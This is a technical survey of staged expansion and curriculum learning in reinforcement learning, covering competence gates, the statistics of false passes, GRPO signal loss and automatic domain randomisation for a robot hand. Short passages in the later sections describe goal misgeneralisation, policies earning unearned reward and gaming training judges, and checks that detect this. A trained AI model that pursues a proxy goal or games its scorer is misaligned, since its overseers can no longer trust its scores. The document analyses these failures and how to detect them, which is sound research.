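# Staged expansion of training and test scenarios, and how learned policies generalise beyond them

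## What staged expansion of scenarios is

Staged expansion is a way of training an artificial agent by trial and error. Training begins with a few easy situations and adds harder or more varied ones only after the agent has passed a test on those it already has. A language model might start by sorting three numbers and work up to thirty, and a simulated robot might start on flat ground and work up to stairs. Researchers do this for two reasons. Some tasks are so hard that an agent starting on them directly learns very slowly or not at all, and an agent that has practised on a narrow set of situations often fails outside it. Learning speed and robustness need to be tested separately, because a method can improve the first without improving the second.

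A *policy* is a learned rule, usually a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to what it does. A language model trained by trial and error is also a policy, because it observes the text so far and picks the next piece. A *scenario* is one specific situation in which the policy acts and receives a score, such as a maze layout, a set of physics parameters or a generated problem. A *rollout* is one attempt at a scenario, and its *return* is the sum of the rewards collected along the way. A mathematics problem often has a single reward at the end, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The *training distribution* is the set of scenarios that the policy can meet in training at a given time, with their probabilities.

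A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, a long list of numbers written θ. *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)* (Parker-Holder, Rajan and colleagues, 2022) states the aim of reinforcement learning as finding the weights that maximise J(θ) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is a factor of at most 1 that can make later rewards count for less, and E is the average over rollouts. The policy chooses actions partly at random, without being shown the right ones. The training program compares the returns and computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the weights to make the choices from better rollouts more probable. It then moves the weights a small step in that direction and collects new rollouts.

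A policy can learn only from behaviour it already produces occasionally. If no rollout reaches the exit of a maze, there is no success to make more likely. In *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020) therefore see the main difficulty as ordering tasks so that what the policy learned on one yields useful experience on the next.

### The loop

Most versions of the method fit a few lines:

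```
scenarios ← a few easy ones
repeat until the compute budget runs out:
    train:  update the policy on rollouts from scenarios
    test:   rate ← success rate on the hardest scenarios so far
    if rate ≥ threshold:
        scenarios ← scenarios + harder or more varied ones
at the end: score the policy on held-out scenarios
```

The "if" line is the *competence gate*. Apart from the gate and the expansion that follows it, this is ordinary reinforcement learning. The designer still has to choose the threshold, whether to keep old scenarios, and a rule for picking new ones. That rule may follow a sequence of increasing difficulty written in advance, or it may use an estimate such as regret, the gap between the best return achievable in a scenario and the policy's return.

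An early example is *Training and Tracking in Robotics* (1985), in which Selfridge, Sutton and Barto simulated a cart that must keep a pole upright while rolling along a short track. Their policy was a table that divided the possible states into 162 regions, and it learned whether to push left or right in each. On a 2-metre track, the system failed more than 250 times on average before it managed 10,000 time steps, about 3.3 minutes, without a failure. The researchers then began with a 4.8-metre track and shortened it to 4, 3 and 2 metres, moving on each time the system met the same criterion. The system failed 64, 4, 9 and 5 times on the four tracks, or 82 times in all. Each track replaced the previous one, so the set of scenarios shifted rather than expanded, and the benefit was faster learning on a single simulated task.

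*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) trains language models on programs that generate problems at numbered difficulty levels and check the answers. In sorting, for example, training starts at level 0, and higher levels have longer arrays. Once the model has done enough rollouts at the current top level, the program raises that level by one if at least 90% were correct. It drops the easiest levels when the range exceeds a set width.

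The idea comes from animal training. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* defines *shaping* as reinforcing successive approximations to a target response. Peterson (2004), in *A day of great illumination*, reports that the psychologist B. F. Skinner first shaped a response by hand in 1943, in a Minneapolis flour mill. Shaping changes what earns the reward, whereas staged expansion usually leaves the scoring alone and changes the situations. In 1993 Elman reported that a network learned a simple grammar better by starting small, which Rohde and Plaut disputed in 1999. In 1994 Sanger taught robot arms through gradually harder tasks. Around the same time, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff argued in *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics* that the artificial evolution of robot controllers should be incremental. These training strategies are now usually called curriculum learning, a name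 given to them by Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) in *Curriculum Learning*.

### Fixed ranges and timetables

Two related methods lack the gate. *Domain randomisation* trains on scenarios whose parameters are drawn at random from a distribution that stays fixed throughout training, for example all friction values between two limits. The limits don't change with the policy's performance, so the designer has to guess a good range beforehand.

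Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, measured how much that guess matters by varying the starting postures of simulated walkers. A two-legged walker trained from nearly identical postures earned an average return of 2,459 from such postures, but less than 10 when it started anywhere in the full range of its joints. Training on the full range from the outset raised the second figure to 585. That score is still low, but how low is hard to judge because some of those postures may leave the walker little chance of walking away. A simulated half-cheetah was an exception, scoring slightly higher on the full range after narrow training (2,118) than after wide training (2,002). Reda and colleagues think this is because its body settles into similar positions after a fall, wherever it started.

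Staged expansion starts with a narrow range of scenarios and widens it. It can be combined with randomisation. If a program widens the limits of a randomised simulator each time the policy passes a test, that is still staged expansion, even though scenarios within those limits are drawn at random.

The other related method reorders a fixed dataset on a timetable. In one experiment, Bengio and colleagues trained a language model on text from Wikipedia. The first pass used only passages made up of the 5,000 most frequent words, and each later pass added another 5,000 words, up to 20,000. The model ended slightly ahead of one that had the whole vocabulary from the start (an average log rank of 2.78 for the correct next word against 2.83, where lower is better). The vocabulary grew on schedule, regardless of how well the model was performing. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the pace was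 "fixed arbitrarily" and suggest adding examples near the border of what the learner can already do, which is close to what the gated loop does.

Bengio and colleagues formally define a curriculum as a sequence of training distributions that grow steadily more diverse and in which no example ever loses weight. The sliding range later used by Zeng and colleagues breaks the second condition because it eventually drops the easiest problems from training. This saves rollouts but also removes the practice that might protect earlier skills.

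### Why very easy and very hard scenarios teach nothing

For language models the case for adjusting difficulty rests on a short calculation. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the policy attempt one problem n times and scores the attempts against each other. In simplified form its gradient is

(1/n) Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log π(yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the i-th attempt, rᵢ its reward, r̄ the average reward of the group, and ∇ log π(yᵢ) the change in weights that would make that attempt more probable. Suppose that three of eight attempts are correct. The average is 0.375, so each correct attempt gets a push of +0.625 and each wrong one a push of −0.375. Now suppose that all eight are wrong, or all eight right. Every difference is zero, and the problem contributes nothing to the update, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026)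 sets out in a corollary.

If the n attempts in a group are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all of them succeed with probability pⁿ and all of them fail with probability (1−p)ⁿ. These two events can't both happen, so the chance that a group gives no signal is pⁿ + (1−p)ⁿ.

| Success rate p | No signal, n = 8 | No signal, n = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 17% | 2.8% |
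| 0.1 or 0.9 | 43% | 19% |
| 0.02 or 0.98 | 85% | 72% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% | 85% |

The formula treats all-wrong and all-right groups alike, but they need opposite remedies. *I-SDPO* (2026), a paper on a related training method, notes that only an all-wrong group represents a failure to find a solution. An all-right group is a sign that the problem has become too easy for the policy.

Aphale and Liu (2026) prove the formula in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* and show that the expected variance of the scores within a group is p(1−p)(n−1)/n. The factor p(1−p), which some methods call *learnability* and use to choose scenarios, peaks at p = 0.5. They also calculate that more than half of all groups are dead when the success rate is below 8.3% for groups of eight, 4.2% for sixteen and 2.1% for thirty-two. Doubling the number of attempts therefore only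 halves the threshold, which makes it an inefficient way to help a policy with problems far beyond its ability. In one of their runs, a coding model's success rate fell from 8.5% to 2% within 150 training steps, and at 2% the formula gives an 85% share of dead groups. This share is an estimate, because the 2% was measured on a separate set of 40 test problems. The success rate fell because the model's answers had become too uniform, not because the problems had become harder, but the same arithmetic applies in both cases.

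An average success rate can be misleading. A policy that always solves half of its problems and never solves the other half averages 50%, the best value in the table, but learns nothing from any of them. The formula therefore has to be applied to each problem's success rate before the results are averaged.

One partial remedy, which Zeng and colleagues also use, is to discard groups whose rollouts all get the same score and draw new ones until the batch is full. This keeps those groups out of the update, but generating their rollouts still takes compute. With a success rate of p = 0.01 and n = 8 rollouts per group, it takes about 13 groups on average, or a little over 100 rollouts, to find one with mixed results. Adjusting the difficulty beforehand avoids much of this computation.

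A gradient of exactly zero is a problem specific to pass-or-fail scores compared within a group. A walking robot rewarded for every metre gets a different return from almost every rollout, so its gradient is rarely exactly zero. The argument for starting such a robot on easy scenarios is the older one that a robot which falls over at once never reaches the states in which it could learn to walk.

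### Gate scenarios and held-out scenarios

Passing the gate is weaker evidence of a policy's ability than it looks. In the method of Zeng and colleagues, the gate's success rate is calculated from the training rollouts themselves, so it is a training score. Even if a designer reserved some scenarios for the gate and never computed a gradient on them, they would still be part of training, because their results decide what the policy practises next and for how long. The loop also repeats the test until the policy passes, so the passing score is partly due to luck.

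Even a perfectly measured pass shows only that the policy can handle new samples of the kind it has been practising on. A model that sorts new arrays has not merely memorised old ones, but its success is little evidence of how it would do on other kinds of task. When Selfridge and colleagues biased the force on their cart, roughly as if the track were tilted, the system learned to balance the pole to criterion, but what it had learned did not work well for the opposite tilt. It managed both only after several rounds of training on each.

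Claims about generalisation therefore need *held-out scenarios*, used neither for training nor for the gate. Zeng and colleagues built 400 problem generators, set 50 aside at random, and trained on up to 256 of the remaining 350. They drew 50 problems from each held-out generator. For their study of sorting, they also set aside 4,000 new sorting problems to measure skill at the trained task separately from skill at unfamiliar tasks. A policy could pass the gate at successive levels but improve on only one of these two measures.

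### Four meanings of "out of distribution"

A scenario is *out of distribution* (OOD) if it lies outside the training distribution. The term is of little use without specifying how the scenario differs from the training distribution, and experiments on staged expansion use it in four ways.

The mildest out-of-distribution (OOD) case is a harder version of a trained scenario, such as an array of twenty numbers for a model trained on arrays of ten. These longer arrays stop being OOD if the next expansion adds them to training. Zeng and colleagues designed their levels so that being able to solve a harder problem implies being able to solve easier ones. The reverse does not hold, so success on longer arrays has to be measured.

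An unseen family of scenarios is a bigger step than a larger instance of a familiar one. For example, a model that has learned to sort might be given a Sudoku. Zeng and colleagues' 50 held-out generators test this kind of generalisation. Longer arrays would not, because the task would still be sorting.

A policy trained in simulation may also have to work in the real world. The task stays the same, but the physics differs in ways the designer could not simulate or did not anticipate. For example, bearings wear and viscosities change with temperature, as Selfridge and colleagues noted in 1985.

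The remaining meaning of generalisation concerns the goal. Suppose every training maze has its exit beside a red door. "Go to the exit" and "go to the red door" then earn the same return in every rollout, so the gradient does not favour the intended goal over the proxy. Larger and more tangled mazes do not help as long as the door and the exit stay together, and the policy can pass every gate. Only a maze that puts them in different places can reveal which goal the policy has learned. If the policy navigates skilfully to the door and ignores the exit, its skill has generalised but the intended goal has not, a failure known as *goal misgeneralisation*. A high score on harder mazes, on new kinds of maze or on a real robot is compatible with either goal, unless some of those tests also separate the door from the exit.

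## Testing whether a policy is ready for harder scenarios

A competence gate depends on the policy's true success rate, which is the fraction of rollouts that would succeed if the policy attempted the current scenarios forever. The training program can only estimate this rate from a sample of rollouts, so it can let through a policy whose true rate is below the threshold (a false pass) or hold back one whose true rate is above it.

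### How often an unready policy passes

Suppose the threshold is 90%, as in the method of Zeng and colleagues, and the policy's true success rate is 85%. In a test of 20 rollouts, the policy passes if it succeeds at least 18 times. If the rollouts are independent, the binomial probability of exactly k successes is C(20,k) × 0.85ᵏ × 0.15²⁰⁻ᵏ. The chance of passing is the sum of the terms for 18, 19 and 20, which is 0.229 + 0.137 + 0.039 = 0.405. In a test of 200 rollouts, the policy needs at least 180 successes, and its chance of passing falls to 0.025.

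| True success rate | Passes 20-rollout test | Passes 200-rollout test |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 21% | under 0.1% |
| 85% | 40% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 68% | 56% |
| 95% | 92% | over 99% |

If the program resets the count after each failure and tests again, the chance of at least one false pass in ten tests is 1 − (1 − 0.405)¹⁰, or 99.4%, for the short test and 23% for the long one. Ten short tests use the same 200 rollouts as one long test, but their combined false-pass risk is 99.4%, compared with 2.5% for the single long test. Keeping the risk over ten tests to about 5% takes roughly 340 rollouts per test.

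This calculation assumes that the policy stays at 85%. If the policy is still improving, a false pass may only promote it slightly early. The risk matters more when the policy has stalled below the threshold, because it will eventually pass by luck if testing continues.

The calculation also assumes that each rollout is an independent draw from the training distribution, but language-model training usually takes several rollouts of each problem. Suppose 200 rollouts consist of eight attempts at each of 25 problems, and the policy either always or never solves a given problem. The test then contains only 25 independent observations, and the chance of a false pass rises from 2.5% to 25%. Adding problems therefore improves a gate more than adding attempts at the same problems.

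### Four kinds of gate

The simplest test is a single pass threshold. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Massively Parallel Simulation for Low-Thrust Multi-Revolution Rendezvous* (2026) sets it at 90% when training a simulated spacecraft to reach another. *SimWorld Studio* (2026), where agents navigate generated 3D worlds, lowers the threshold from 80% at the easiest level to 45% at the hardest, and compares it with the average success rate over the last five epochs. This kind of test only moves a policy forward, so a policy that passes before it is ready is not returned to an easier level.

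Expanding scenarios based on performance seems to work better than following a timetable, though the evidence is confounded. Schraner (2022), in *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning*, reports an earlier project on a simulated football game with adjustable difficulty. Raising the difficulty by 0.05 every 100 training iterations gave a best average return of −0.48 on the hard version of the game. Raising it by 0.001 whenever the average return exceeded 0.9 gave a return of 1. Ordinary training reached −1.4. The performance-based version also used steps 50 times smaller, and Schraner credits its advantage over the timetable to the more even increase in difficulty.

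Two thresholds let the training distribution contract as well as expand. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to train language models to call software tools. Each rollout earns −1, 0 or 1. After every batch, the program raises the difficulty by 3 on a scale of about 1 to 100 if the average reward is above 0.5, lowers it by 3 if the average is below 0, and otherwise leaves it alone. The gap between the thresholds keeps small fluctuations in reward from flipping the difficulty up and down. Raising the difficulty too soon does little harm, because the program can lower it again after the next batch. Higher difficulty also brings stricter scoring criteria, so a falling reward may reflect stricter scoring as well as harder tasks.

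A proportional update has no pass mark at all. It adjusts the difficulty d after each step by

d ← clip(d + β(accuracy − τ), 0, D)

where τ is a target accuracy, β sets the step size, D is the highest level, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and D. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SCALER*, applied this rule to 2,739 reasoning environments, each of which is a program that generates problems of one type at a chosen level. Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it to train a model with 4 billion parameters to build and repair web pages. They first ran the untrained model on pages with various planted defects, and defined the levels so that its pass rate fell in roughly equal steps.

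In one of their examples, β is 2, τ is 0.5 and each group has eight rollouts. Six successes out of eight give an accuracy of 0.75, which raises the difficulty by half a level. Eight successes raise it by a full level, and eight failures lower it by one. When d is not a whole number, the program mixes levels. At d = 2.3, for example, it would draw seven of ten problems from level 2 and three from level 3.

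With only eight rollouts and a true success rate of 50%, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, so chance alone typically moves the difficulty by about a third of a level. This noise does much less harm here than at a one-way gate, because if the difficulty drifts too high, accuracy falls and the difficulty comes back down.

The drawback is that a high d doesn't mean the policy has mastered that level. A controller with τ = 0.5 settles where the policy fails half of its rollouts. It also shifts the training distribution upwards instead of adding to it, because levels well below d drop out. Setting τ to 0.9 would require more competence but make the upward and downward steps unequal. With β = 2, a group of rollouts that all succeeded would raise the difficulty by only 0.2 levels, while a group that all failed would lower it by 1.8.

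Learning progress, the recent change in score, can distinguish between policies that a pass threshold treats alike. A policy at 60% and rising probably benefits from more practice on the same scenarios, whereas one stuck at 60% may not. The simplest measure subtracts an earlier average score from a recent one, and it is noisy because both averages contain sampling error. For a policy steady at 85%, the difference between two 20-rollout averages has a standard deviation of 11 points, and with 200 rollouts in each, it is still 3.6 points. Progress is zero both for scenarios the policy has mastered and for those it cannot begin to solve, so a gate that uses progress must also check the score.

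Choubey and colleagues combine these ideas in their rules for when to replace an environment with another, rules they take from Xu and colleagues. The program fits a straight line to an environment's difficulty over the last ten steps and replaces the environment if the slope is zero or negative. It also replaces the environment if the success rate has been zero for five steps or the difficulty has stayed at its maximum for five steps.

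These rules can also give wrong results. If the difficulty fluctuates around a plateau, the slope will be zero or negative about half the time. Xu and colleagues take one problem from each environment per step and run eight rollouts on it, so five steps provide 40 rollouts per environment. A policy with a 5% success rate has a 13% chance of failing all of them. But retirement is temporary, so a wrongly retired environment can return later.

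Choubey and colleagues found that 86% of their groups contained both successes and failures, compared with 55% in a system trained on a fixed set of tasks. If every problem had a success rate of exactly 50%, the figure would be over 99%, so many problems must have been considerably easier or harder for the model than the target. The comparison system also differed in other ways, such as producing each page in a single turn. Expert designers preferred the trained model's pages to the untrained model's in 60% of comparisons on held-out tasks, but the researchers did not measure how much the adaptive difficulty contributed.

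### How strict to make the threshold

A strict threshold reduces false passes, but it keeps the policy practising on scenarios that teach it little. With eight rollouts per group, 43% of groups give no learning signal at a 90% success rate, compared with 6% at 70%.

In *Staying in the Sweet Spot*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) derive a related limit for one update to a policy with accuracy a, under a penalty of strength β for moving away from its previous behaviour (a different β from the step size above). Using an approximation of the objective near the current weights, they show that the update can improve the objective by at most a(1−a)/(2β). Like learnability, this limit is highest at 50% accuracy, and at 90% it is only 36% as high. An actual update may achieve less than the limit. In an experiment, they held accuracy at various targets between 25% and 75% by revealing part of the solution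 to each problem, and the model performed best with the 50% target.

A threshold can also be higher than the policy could reach. *Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Navigation in Unknown Curved Tubular Conduit* (2025) describes a drone that flies through curved tubes and sometimes loses sight of the vanishing point it steers by. The researchers chose moderate thresholds because they expected that thresholds above 90% might leave training stuck at intermediate levels. If the best possible policy succeeds only 88% of the time, it can pass a 90% threshold only if the test overestimates its success rate.

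In the most informative experiment on thresholds, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*) trained a small language model on questions whose details arrive over several turns. Training starts with complete questions, and the average reward on these is the baseline. The program then splits each question into two parts, and adds another part whenever the recent average reward reaches a fraction ρ of the baseline. Once the model reaches this threshold with five parts, a final stage mixes questions of all lengths. Before this training, the model's accuracy on split questions was 58.8% of its accuracy when it got all the details at once.

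| Threshold ρ | Score | Steps before the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| No staging | 63.2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 40.9 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 62.1 | 70 |
| 0.8 | 71.9 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 72.2 | 470 |
| 1.0 | 65.6 | over 1,000 |

The lax threshold, ρ = 0.6, scored lower than training without staging. The strictest threshold scored lower than ρ = 0.8 despite taking over ten times as many steps. The runs differed in total length because training ended 100 steps after the final stage began. Too little training is unlikely to explain the low score at 0.6, because the run without staging was even shorter under that rule. The scores are averages over four kinds of task, and only mathematics and coding appeared in training. They therefore partly measure generalisation, but a single average cannot show whether the threshold affected unfamiliar tasks differently from familiar ones.

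The 2025 and 2026 literature still seems to lack a clean comparison of pass thresholds on held-out scenarios. Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning*, compared thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 for an agent in a game-like world and found 0.7 best, but they measured this on the kinds of task used in training. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports generalisation tests for a simulated two-legged walker. Its variants changed the reward at which training moves on, the number of visits to each scenario, or both. They solved between 7% and 10% of the tests.

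There is better evidence on how far to raise the difficulty. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026) sorted school mathematics problems into five bands by the model's current success rate. Training that stayed in the middle band reached 64.5% on the test set. Training that moved up through the bands reached 65.9% at the fourth, but fell to 64.1% at the fifth. The differences between these three-run averages are small, but they suggest that problems somewhat harder than the middle band can be worth practising, even though they produce fewer groups that mix right and wrong answers.

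### What a passing score can hide

A policy that always solves nine types of problem and never the tenth can pass a test that requires 90% success, even if the next level depends on the missing skill. Choubey and colleagues report a milder version of this problem. On tasks like those in training, the share of a client's requirements that their model met rose from 55% to 75%, but the model was twice as likely to lose a requirement that had to survive a later edit as one that was explicitly stated.

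One remedy is to test each group separately. Volovikova and colleagues calculate a success rate for every skill, such as collecting wood, and train only on plans that contain at most one skill the agent has not yet mastered. With expert-written plans, their agent mastered 14 skills, compared with 5 when it trained on all plans from the start. Automatic domain randomisation similarly tests the policy at the boundaries of each simulator setting's range.

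Testing each group separately takes far more data. Splitting 200 rollouts among ten groups leaves 20 for each, and a policy with a true success rate of 90% in every group would pass all ten tests at once only 2% of the time. Volovikova and colleagues avoid this by letting skills pass at different times, but their program never removes a skill from the mastered list, so a skill that passes by luck stays there.

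Errors in the scorer are harder to fix, because more rollouts do not reduce them. If a scorer accepts one wrong answer in three, a policy with a true success rate of 85% has a measured rate of 90%, however many rollouts are run. *GEPA-Curator* (2026), which improves agents' prompts instead of their weights, reports that an unreliable language-model judge made some tasks look difficult but learnable. In the extreme case, a judge that decides at random gives a success rate of 50%, which many proportional controllers target, so the policy trains on noise.

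Choubey and colleagues checked how much reward a policy could earn without doing the task. They had set a limit of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, but three of their seven task families exceeded it. In one, the policy was supposed to adapt a desktop page to other screen sizes, and leaving the page untouched earned 0.48 because its buttons and other functions still worked. The difficulty controller counts a rollout as a success only if it also exceeds a separate reward threshold, so unearned reward does not automatically produce false passes, but the threshold has to be well above what an idle policy earns.

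As a further safeguard, the program compares the reward from the judges used in training with a second score, from human experts or a judge kept out of training. If the training reward rises while the second score stays flat or falls, the program suspends the environment until a person has reviewed it. This can catch a policy that has learned to get high scores from the training judges without performing better, as long as whoever gives the second score doesn't make the same errors. It would not catch a policy that pursues a proxy goal if the proxy and the intended goal lead to the same behaviour in every test.

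*Sensi* (2026) describes an extreme case of an agent passing readiness tests without learning the skill being tested. The agent is a language model that learns to play games by building up notes, without any change to its weights. It had to learn what each action does, then how the game's energy system works, and so on, moving to the next item when a score for its understanding reached a threshold. It completed the whole sequence but had drawn the wrong conclusions, and it won no levels, while an earlier version had won two.

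## Widening the range of a simulator

A competence gate widens the ranges of a simulator's friction, masses and delays only while the policy performs well enough, so the designer doesn't have to guess how wide they should be. Training starts with a single value for each parameter. OpenAI trained a robot hand this way in 2019, and other researchers have since applied the idea to robot arms and walking robots.

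### Automatic domain randomisation

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) introduced automatic domain randomisation (ADR) to train a five-fingered hand entirely in simulation. In the simpler of the paper's two tasks, the hand turns a block to a requested orientation. Getting the block within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target counts as a success, and the program then sets a new target. A rollout ends when the hand drops the block, runs out of time or reaches 50 successes, and its score is the number of successes.

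ADR stores a lower limit φᵢᴸ and an upper limit φᵢᴴ for each of the simulator's d adjustable parameters, and draws each parameter independently and uniformly between its limits. At the start, both limits equal a value calibrated on the real hand, so the training distribution contains only one world. About half of the rollouts then draw every parameter from its current range. The other half test the limits:

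1. The program picks a parameter at random, and one of its two limits.
2. It fixes the parameter at that limit and draws all the others from their current ranges.
3. It runs the policy in the resulting world and stores the score under that limit.
4. When a limit has collected 240 scores, the program averages them and clears the store.
5. If the average is at least 20, the limit moves outwards by 0.02. If it is 10 or less, the limit moves inwards by 0.02. Otherwise it stays where it is.

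A threshold of 20 successes out of a possible 50 is stricter than it may look, because a single drop ends the rollout. If every turn of the block had the same chance of success, an average of 20 would require about 96% reliability per turn, and an average of 10 about 91%. The policy also learns from the test rollouts, so their scores are training scores.

The procedure is slow, because moving one limit by a full unit takes at least 50 passes, or 12,000 test rollouts. It also tests only one extreme at a time, so a policy can pass with a very heavy block and with very slippery fingers without facing a test that deliberately combines the two.

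Akkaya and colleagues measure the breadth of the training distribution by its entropy. A uniform distribution over a range of width w has density 1/w, and its entropy is ln w. Because the parameters are independent, their entropies add up, and dividing by d gives the average per parameter:

H = (1/d) Σᵢ ln(φᵢᴴ − φᵢᴸ)

The entropy H is measured in nats per dimension, where a nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Doubling every range adds ln 2 to each ln w, so H rises by ln 2, or about 0.69. Doubling one range out of twenty raises it by only 0.035. Negative values are normal, because any width below 1 has a negative logarithm. The widths are in ADR's internal units, some of which enter the physics through an exponential. The entropy is therefore useful for comparing runs on the same simulator but does not directly measure physical variety. By the end of training on the block,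 gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s², the block's edge from 4.6 to 6.4 cm and its mass from 23 to 179 g.

### Results on the real hand

The researchers tested each policy ten times on the real hand and 500 times in simulation. The manual policy in the table below trained on fixed ranges that OpenAI had chosen by hand for an earlier project. The first three ADR policies are snapshots of a single run.

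| Policy | Training time | Entropy | Mean successes, simulation | Mean successes, real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, fixed ranges | 13.8 days | at most −0.348 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| ADR, early | 0.6 days | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| ADR, middle | 4.4 days | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| ADR, late | 13.8 days | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, larger run | longer | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| ADR, largest run | longer | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

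With the same network and learning settings and almost the same training time, ADR averaged 13.3 successes on the real hand and manual randomisation averaged 2.7. Individual trials ranged from 2 to 38 successes for ADR and from 0 to 11 for the manual policy, but the gap between the averages is nearly three times its standard error. That error covers only variation between trials, not between training runs, because the comparison used one run per method.

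In simulation, the manual policy scored slightly higher than the ADR policy, 42.5 against 40.5. The simulated tests used essentially the same ranges the manual policy had trained on, whereas the ADR policy had never trained directly on that distribution. The manual policy's good score within its training distribution was of little use for predicting how it would do on the real hand.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of staging, because the ADR policy also ended with broader ranges. The entropy difference of at least 0.47 means its ranges were on average at least 1.6 times as wide. The manual ranges were also out of date. A policy trained on them for the earlier project had averaged 18.8 successes, but only 4.0 when the researchers ran it again after changing the hand and the simulation. ADR had the practical advantage that nobody had to retune the ranges after such changes.

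Across the three snapshots, success on the real hand rises with entropy, but so does training time, from less than a day to almost two weeks. The later policies may have done better because they were trained in more varied simulations, trained for longer, or both. The two larger runs also used more computing power.

The Rubik's cube results have the same problem. A standard solver worked out the moves, and the policy had to carry them out by flipping the cube and rotating its top face. A full scramble took 43 successful operations. In the two comparable runs of about two weeks, the manual policy averaged 1.8 operations and the ADR policy 3.8. The best ADR policy averaged 26.8 and completed the full sequence in two of ten trials, using sensors inside the cube to track its faces. With cameras alone, it averaged 12.8 and never finished. That policy had trained for months, accumulating roughly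 13,000 years of simulated experience, while the researchers changed the simulator, the algorithm and the network.

### Staging with the final range held fixed

To find out whether the gradual widening mattered, Akkaya and colleagues took the ranges that ADR had reached at four points and trained a new policy from scratch on each, keeping the ranges fixed throughout. They trained a fifth policy with ordinary ADR, starting from a single world. All five trained on the block task for the same time, and they were tested repeatedly in simulation on the manually chosen ranges.

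The ADR policy reached a high score much sooner than any of the others, and the wider the fixed range, the longer training took. This is good evidence that staging speeds up learning. It does not show that staging produces a better final policy, because a slower run might catch up with more training. Akkaya and colleagues hypothesise that on a sufficiently hard task, a policy that started with a very wide range would never learn at all.

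The test is also a weak measure of performance in the outer parts of the widest ranges. Three of the four fixed training distributions were broader, by entropy, than the test distribution, so a policy could score well without mastering the extremes it had trained on. None of the fixed-range policies in this experiment were run on the real hand.

### Adapting during a rollout

A policy can succeed in many different worlds either by using one cautious behaviour that works tolerably in all of them or by inferring which world it is in and adjusting. The second approach requires memory. Akkaya and colleagues used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries a set of numbers forward from one time step to the next. Its weights do not change during a test, so any adaptation has to happen in those numbers.

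The researchers looked for adaptation in 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand flipped the cube 50 times. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average and later ones about 4. They excluded trials that ended before 50 flips, because losing the more difficult worlds partway through could have lowered the later averages. The improvement could still have come from the cube settling into a better position in the hand, so they wiped the policy's memory after the tenth and thirtieth flips while leaving the cube where it was. Flips immediately slowed down and then sped up again, so part of the improvement must have depended on the memory's contents.

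Changing the simulated physics partway through a trial had a similar effect and temporarily made drops more likely. When the researchers disabled a random joint, the failure rate jumped and then gradually fell. The policy never quite matched its performance in trials where the joint had been broken from the start, possibly because its memory still held information about the intact hand.

To find out what the policy's memory contained, the researchers trained a small separate network to predict from the LSTM's internal state whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy was close to chance at the start of a rollout and rose above 80% within seconds. Accuracy for the cube's mass was only 50–60% on the Rubik's task, perhaps because mass matters less when the hand turns the cube slowly. On the block task, accuracy for size rose from 68% for the early ADR policy to 83% for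 the larger run. Policies trained on broader ranges were again trained for longer, and the researchers did not compare a staged policy with one trained on an equally broad fixed range. The experiments therefore show that a policy with memory can adapt, but not that it needs staged expansion to learn to do so.

### Widening all parameters together

ADR can move only one limit with each batch of 240 scores. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, replaced this procedure with a single optimisation problem, which they call DORAEMON. Let ν be the distribution of the simulator's parameters, H(ν) its entropy and G the policy's success rate on it. The program looks for

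the ν with the largest H(ν), subject to G ≥ α

where α is a success rate that the designer chooses, usually 0.5. A second constraint limits how far ν can move in one update, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

The program needs to know how the policy would do on a distribution it has not tried yet. It estimates this by reweighting the rollouts it already has:

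Ĝ = (1/K) Σₖ [ν_new(ξₖ) / ν_old(ξₖ)] σₖ

Here ξₖ stands for the parameters of the k-th rollout, and σₖ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose 10 of 100 rollouts were on an icy floor and 3 of them succeeded, while 81 of the other 90 succeeded. The overall success rate is 84%. To estimate the rate if half of all floors were icy, the program weights each icy rollout by 5 and each of the others by 0.56, which gives 60%. This is above 50%, so the change would satisfy the success constraint. But the estimate for ice comes from only ten rollouts, and such estimates become less reliable as the new distribution moves further from the old one, which is why the second constraint is needed.

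If the success rate drops below α, the program moves to the nearby distribution with the highest estimated success rate before trying to expand again, so the distribution can shrink as well as grow. Tiboni and colleagues found that this step kept the success rate close to its target but did not always improve performance across the full range, because the policy sometimes lost skills it had learned earlier.

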